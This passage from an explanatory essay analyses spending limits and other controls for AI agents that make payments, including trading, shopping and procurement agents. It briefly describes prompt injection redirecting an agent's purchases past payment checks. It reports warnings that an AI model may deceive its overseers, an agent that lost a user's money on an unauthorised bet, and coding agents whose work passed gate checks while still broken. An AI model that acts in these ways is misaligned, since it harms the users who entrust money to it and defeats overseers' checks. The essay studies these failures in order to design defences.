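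Several of the techniques they prefer have counterparts at brokers, including fail-safes, which put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and circuit breakers. They also recommend making actions reversible and applying "least privilege", a computer security principle that gives each user or program only the access its task requires. They cite the trading curbs that followed the 2010 flash crash as an example of good regulation, and they count financial controls among the existing protections against AI that acts against its users' intentions.

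The essay does not discuss spending limits for agents, and one of its arguments both supports and weakens the case for them. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a model can detect misuse, because harm depends on context that the model often lacks. A model that writes a persuasive e-mail can't determine whether it is for marketing or fraud, so they would put the main defences outside the model, for example in e-mail filters. A payment cap is also outside the model, but it has even less context, since it may receive only an amount and a recipient.

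Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to test AI on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. Professional traders seem similarly cautious. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reports that they see the risk of agents going rogue as one reason their own jobs are safe for a while. Adoption may be faster in cryptocurrency. Ang (2026), in *Who's trading your crypto?*, reports that Alex Svanevik, who runs the analytics company Nansen, predicts that trading through agents will be the norm by 2028. Both forecasts come from people with a stake in the outcome. If Svanevik is right, agents will spread quickly in a market that the securities rule mostly does not cover.

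*AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that AI could differ fundamentally from earlier technologies even if its effects are gradual, though its author thinks their policy conclusions may be correct. This dispute matters less for spending limits than for many other safeguards, because a cap can block a payment whatever kind of technology requests it. But the cap works only if the agent has no other way to pay, and a more capable agent would be better at finding one.

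### A loop and a $50 purchase

Suppose a small company has an agent that buys supplies and online services. The company caps each payment at $200 and the total at $400 a day. A bug sends the agent into a loop, and it pays the same supplier $20 five times a second. Every payment is far below the $200 cap, but the total reaches $400 after 20 payments, which takes four seconds, and the software refuses the rest.

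| Limits in force | Most that the loop can spend |
|---|---|
| $200 per payment, no daily cap | $270,000 in 45 minutes |
| $200 per payment and $400 a day | $400 a day |
| The same limits on each of fifty agents, no shared cap | $20,000 a day |
| The same limits on fifty agents, with a shared cap of $3,000 a day | $3,000 a day |

Once the loop has used up the daily cap, the software refuses good purchases too. The loop can also start again when the cap resets, so a fault that nobody notices over a three-day weekend costs $1,200. The software should therefore suspend an agent that reaches its cap until a person has checked it.

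Fifty agents that run the same software may well develop the same fault at the same time. If each normally spends $30 a day, or $1,500 between them, a shared daily cap of $3,000 leaves plenty of room. But eight faulty agents could use all of it and stop the other 42 from buying anything.

Now suppose the agent has no bug, and an employee asks it to tidy up the company's list of 20,000 customers. It finds an online service that will do this for $50, pays, and uploads the names, home addresses and order histories. The service does the work for a fair price, but it also keeps a copy of the list and sells it to fraudsters.

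The payment was a quarter of the agent's cap. A $40 cap would have blocked it, but only by luck, and would also have blocked many harmless purchases. No cap can measure this harm, because it would have been the same if the service had been free. Least privilege would have prevented it, since an agent that buys supplies doesn't need to read the customer list. The company had a limit that could stop a payment in both cases, but only the loop did harm in proportion to what it spent.

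### Five assumptions behind the market rule

The loop resembles Knight's accident much more closely than the upload does. The difference comes from five assumptions behind the market access rule, which are reasonable for share trading. The table shows how well they hold for an agent that shops for a person, one that trades shares through a broker, and one that buys computing services such as data, server time or calls to AI models.

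| Assumption | Shopping agent | Trading agent | Agent buying computing services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions are standard and have a known price | Partly: the total is clear but the terms vary | Yes, for listed shares | Partly: the unit price is known but the quantity often isn't |
| Every action passes one gateway | Only if the agent has one way to pay | Yes, at each broker | Rarely |
| The danger is error, not an attacker | No | Partly | No |
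| Harm falls mainly on the payer and grows with the money | Often | Mostly | Not when the service itself can do damage |
| A licensed body keeps the gate | Partly | Yes | Often not |

### Standard actions with a known price

An order for shares has a few fixed fields, and a broker can compare its price with a public quote. The broker can check a trading agent's orders the same way, however strange the reasoning behind them, because the agent's decisions have to end in the same kind of order. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 185 studies and found 80 in which the system produced actions such as orders or portfolio weights and the researchers tested the results. Only 47 of those 80 studies explicitly reported transaction costs. The other 33 give little idea of whether an agent would lose money by trading too often, which could happen even if every order had a sensible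 price.

Computing services usually publish a price per unit, but an agent may not know how many units a task will take. The Machine Payments Protocol, from the payments companies Stripe and Tempo, offers one way to handle this. An agent can set money aside at the start of a session and then sign small vouchers as it uses the service, according to *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of agents that buy and sell. The money set aside should act as a hard cap on spending, however many units the task takes.

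The assumption fits shopping worst. A $300 flight may or may not be refundable or include a bag, and a price check covers neither term. One remedy is to make more of the terms readable by software. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) proposes standard steps for a quote, a hold with a time limit, delivery, payment and refund. During the hold, a third party or a program keeps the buyer's money in escrow until certain conditions are met.

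Under the protocol, which grew out of a study of travel agencies, merchants' systems would calculate refunds. An owner's software could then refuse, for instance, any booking that would cost more than $50 to cancel. More purchases would become reversible, unlike most of Knight's trades. But the protocol is still a draft, and merchants would have to adapt their booking systems. A hold also helps only if somebody notices the mistake before the hold expires.

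### A single gateway

A broker can add up a customer's orders because they all pass through its systems. This also works for a trading agent with one account, but a customer with two brokers has two separate limits. Other agents may have many more ways to pay. Mao and colleagues assess five payment protocols for agents, and an agent might also have a card and an account with a cloud provider. If each has a separate cap, the agent can spend up to the sum of the caps, just as copies of an agent can when each copy has its own.

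Companies' internal systems can leave a similar gap. In *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap*, an article from the consultancy PwC, Acciarri and Sullivan (2026) warn that agents' transactions cross platforms, while each platform's controls cover only that platform. For example, an agent might add a new supplier in one system, approve the supplier's invoice in a second and pay it in a third. Companies often divide these tasks among several people to prevent fraud, and an agent with access to all three systems removes that protection.

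The owner can create a single gateway by giving the agent one wallet and no other means of payment. This works well for shopping. A single gateway is harder to create for an agent allowed to start servers, because it can run up a bill without making a payment. The limit then has to be at the cloud provider, which can refuse to start another server.

### Error or attack

Pre-trade checks mainly guard against honest mistakes, such as typing errors and runaway programs, which don't adjust to the limit. An attacker can adjust to it. If many agents have a $200 cap, a fraudulent shop will charge $199. The cap still protects each owner from a larger loss, but an attacker who fools 10,000 agents once each collects nearly $2 million without exceeding anyone's limit.

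Mao and colleagues examined each pair of parts in an agent's system, such as its reasoning and its payment system, to see whether a breach of the first could harm the second without triggering the second's defences. They identified 12 such routes. In a simple case, a prompt injection changes what the agent decides to buy, and the payment system receives a correctly signed request. The researchers mark the routes with little direct evidence as more speculative.

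An attacker would find it harder to steal shares from a brokerage account through ordinary orders, since the shares stay in the customer's name. But someone could publish false news, wait for agents to sell, as agents did in the simulated market, and buy at the lower price. The agents' orders could pass every check. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Commissioner Warns of Agentic AI Risks* reports that Kristin Johnson, a commissioner at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, listed hijacking among the risks of agents in markets.

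The agent might also be the adversary. Alexander Sokol, founder of the risk software company CompatibL, told a conference in London that firms should watch AI models as closely as they watch rogue traders, because a model may hide its behaviour and lie (Energy Risk's *Treat AI models as would-be hackers, says quant*). Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an important but ordinary engineering problem. A cap outside the agent's control is useful in either case, because it doesn't rely on anything the agent reports.

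A list of approved recipients makes attacks harder, because the attacker must then corrupt someone on the list or get onto the list themselves. An agent that buys computing services from five suppliers can easily work with such a list, but a shopping agent is less useful with one, since people want it to find shops they don't already know.

### Who bears the harm

Knight lost its own money, and lost more as its positions grew, so it had a strong reason to want working limits, although its orders also hurt some other traders. With the $50 upload, by contrast, the damage was far larger than the payment and fell largely on the customers. An agent that buys computing services can do even more with $50, such as renting a server that sends spam or attacks websites.

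According to Narayanan and Kapoor, companies compete by cutting safety when they can pass the costs to others, and regulation can stop this by making the companies pay. They think this is easier in transport, where investigators can usually trace an accident to a faulty product, than in social media, where researchers still dispute what caused the harm. Agents fall between the two. An agent's payment can be traced to the agent's owner, but the record may not show whether a mistake came from the model, the merchant or a vague instruction.

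The law may put much of the cost back on the owner. Mark McCreary, a partner at the law firm Fox Rothschild, told GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, that companies may be strictly liable for what their agents do, which means they would have to pay even if they were not at fault. This would give companies a reason to control what agents can see and do as well as what they spend. The incentive would be weaker for an owner who couldn't afford to pay for the damage.

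### A licensed gatekeeper

The SEC can punish a broker whose pre-trade risk checks are poor. Losing a licence can matter a great deal. Narayanan and Kapoor think the self-driving car company Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo largely because it lost its licence. A trading agent's orders still pass through a licensed broker. Many shopping agents also pay through regulated banks and card companies, but the agent's spending limit is often just a setting that the owner chooses. The only limit on an agent that buys computing services may be a few lines in its owner's program.

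Even banks have little guidance specific to agents. In April 2026, US bank regulators revised their guidance on managing the risks of models. In *Agent Risk Management*, the blogger quintona notes that the revised guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly, but still finds its general approach useful for agents.

A gate can work without a licence, because a wallet provider that holds the signing key can refuse a payment whether or not the law requires it to. Knight had a licence, but none of its limits could stop the router. A licence mainly adds a duty to choose sensible limits, with a penalty for failing to do so. The companies now writing payment standards might not create such a duty. Wagman thinks private standards suit identity checks and payment flows but not liability, since each company involved would rather someone else paid.

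### Authorised, delivered and wrong

A purchase can pass every check and still be a mistake. Wagman gives the example of a user who asks an agent to plan a family holiday for $5,000. The agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer without checked bags from the airline's agent. The user authorised every payment and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered, so the ordinary card dispute process may not settle who should bear the loss.

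In *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail*, the programmer Meiklejohn (2026) describes a similar failure with AI agents that wrote software. Before an agent could submit a change, it needed a permit, a file of proof and passing tests. The agents supplied all of these, but none of the tests checked whether the web page opened without crashing. The gate stopped agents that forgot a requirement, but it let through broken code that met them all, and then hindered the emergency repair. This is only one person's experience, but any check can fail in this way if it measures something easier than what the user wants.

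Payment companies hope to reduce such disputes with signed mandates. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records what a user asked for and approved. The user's device or account signs this record cryptographically with a secret key, and others can check the signature with the matching public key. If anyone changes the record, the signature no longer matches. A merchant can therefore prove that a user approved a $600 booking for two people. In early 2026, Mao and colleagues described AP2 as a proposal without a widely adopted reference implementation.

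As Wagman points out, the signature can't prove that the agent understood the user or acted in the user's interest. Suppose a user asks for a hotel "for the long weekend" and the agent enters the dates of the weekend before. The user glances at the request and approves it. The mandate is valid proof that the user approved the wrong dates, which could make it harder for the user to get the money back.

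Wagman proposes that mandates should also record what the user wants, including priorities, acceptable trade-offs and conditions such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". Software can check that condition if the merchant states its refund terms clearly. It can check "close to the beach" only if the mandate gives a distance, and the mandate won't cover luggage if the user never thinks to mention it. Richer mandates would prevent the mistakes that users foresee, and a cap on the whole trip would still limit the cost of mistakes they don't foresee.

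Conflicts of interest are harder to detect. OpenAI took no share of ChatGPT Wallet purchases at launch, but Wagman expects that some platforms will eventually earn money from merchants. An agent could then choose a $180 product from a paying merchant over an equally good one at $140, and a $200 cap would not block the purchase. Brokers and financial advisers already must disclose conflicts and act in the customer's best interest, and Wagman wants similar standards for agents.

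### Proving that a trade obeys the rules

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes replacing a broker's simple comparisons with mathematical proofs. Compliance staff write their policies in ordinary English, and an AI model called Aristotle translates them into Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. When a trading agent proposes an order, the system generates a mathematical statement that the order obeys the policies. The order goes to market only if Lean can verify the statement.

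Rashie's example of a policy is "Do not execute trades exceeding 10% of the firm's available daily capital." Suppose a firm has $100 million available and its agent wants to buy 50,000 shares of Apple at $250 each. The order is worth $12.5 million, which exceeds the $10 million limit, so the proof fails. No argument from the agent can change this result. But for a market order the $250 comes from a data feed, and if that price is wrong, a bad order can still pass even though the proof is correct.

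The translation from English is the weakest step. The policy leaves unclear whether 10 percent applies to each trade or to the whole day, and whether "available" capital shrinks as the firm spends it. The table shows what happens if the agent keeps proposing $9 million trades.

| Reading of the policy | Trades allowed | Capital used |
|---|---|---|
| Each trade may use 10% of the capital at the start of the day | 11, after which too little money is left | $99 million |
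| Each trade may use 10% of the capital still left | 2 | $18 million |
| All of the day's trades together may use 10% | 1 | $9 million |

Lean would accept a correct translation of any of these readings. It can prove that a trade obeys the formal rule, but not that the formal rule is what the compliance staff meant. Rashie calls part of this problem "formalization drift". An attacker might reword a text so that the model confuses a forbidden action with a permitted one, and Lean would then accept the violation. Rashie suggests a fixed table that links each financial term to one formal symbol. This would keep the terms consistent but would not show which reading the staff intended.

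Rashie plans to measure translation errors in an early trial by comparing the system's decisions with those of human reviewers, but reports no error rate yet. The claimed speed of about five microseconds per check comes from Amazon's tests of Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may use a computer system, not from tests on trades.

Rashie's legal claims are also too strong. Rashie argues that a filter that stops 99.9 percent of bad trades fails the rule's requirement of "direct and exclusive control", but that phrase concerns who may adjust the controls. The rule requires only that the controls be "reasonably designed". Rashie also says the system satisfies OCC Bulletin 2011-12, the older bank guidance on models, which regulators rescinded in April 2026.

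An ordinary line of code can check a single limit as definitively as a proof can. Formal methods are more useful when many rules interact. Amazon used Lean to prove that in Cedar a rule forbidding access always overrides one permitting it, whatever order the computer reads them in. A broker could prove that no combination of exemptions lets an order skip the capital check. That would address a weakness, since orders escaped a check at Knight, Citigroup and several of the brokers that FINRA examined.

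### Paying for losses afterwards

Some failures will get past any limit, so another approach is to decide in advance who will pay for them. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes an Agentic Risk Standard modelled on escrow, insurance and construction bonds. For a job such as writing a report, the user risks only the fee, which stays in escrow until someone confirms that the work is acceptable. For a job such as trading, the agent needs the user's money before anyone can judge the result, so the user can buy cover from an underwriter, which accepts the risk in return for a premium. The underwriter may require the agent's provider to put up collateral, which the provider forfeits if the agent fails.

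Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, describes an agent that is asked to convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars but loses it on an unauthorised bet. If the underwriter had put the chance of a total loss at 1 percent, the expected loss would be $100, and the premium might be $130 with costs and profit included. If the provider had posted $2,000 in collateral, the user would get that plus $8,000 from the underwriter. Under this type of settlement standard, which *RAILS* (2026) also describes, a job can end with the fee released, the payment refunded, the collateral forfeited or a claim paid.

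Few people would pay $130 to have an agent exchange $10,000. If the chance of a total loss were 1 in 10,000, the expected loss would be $1 and the cover could be cheap. The standard therefore depends on failure rates that nobody has measured well. Hua and colleagues tested it in a simulation, but they chose the risk levels themselves. The researchers told Lichtenberg that accurate pricing would be the real bottleneck. Agents may also fail together, as the fifty purchasing agents with the same bug did. An underwriter that expected occasional, separate claims could then face thousands in one day.

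Someone also has to decide whether a job has failed. The parties agree beforehand on the task, the deadline and the test of success, and the underwriter pays only for the failures listed in their agreement. Wagman's holidaymaker might have no claim if the agreement said "flights and a hotel for under $5,000". Some systems let another AI agent judge the work, and Mao and colleagues warn that this gives attackers a new target.

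Even so, payments between agents already need protection. The designers of one Ethereum standard for agents' transactions counted more than $3 million in payments that agents made to each other on one platform without escrow or verification, though Mao and colleagues note that the figure is unaudited.

Spending limits could make this kind of cover easier to sell. With the daily cap, an underwriter that covers only the purchasing agent's spending can owe at most $400 for a day's mistakes. The agent's access to the customer list is much harder to insure. Hua and colleagues deal only with money and say that other kinds of loss depend heavily on the circumstances, so the underwriter would have to estimate what 20,000 stolen addresses might cost or exclude that loss from the cover.
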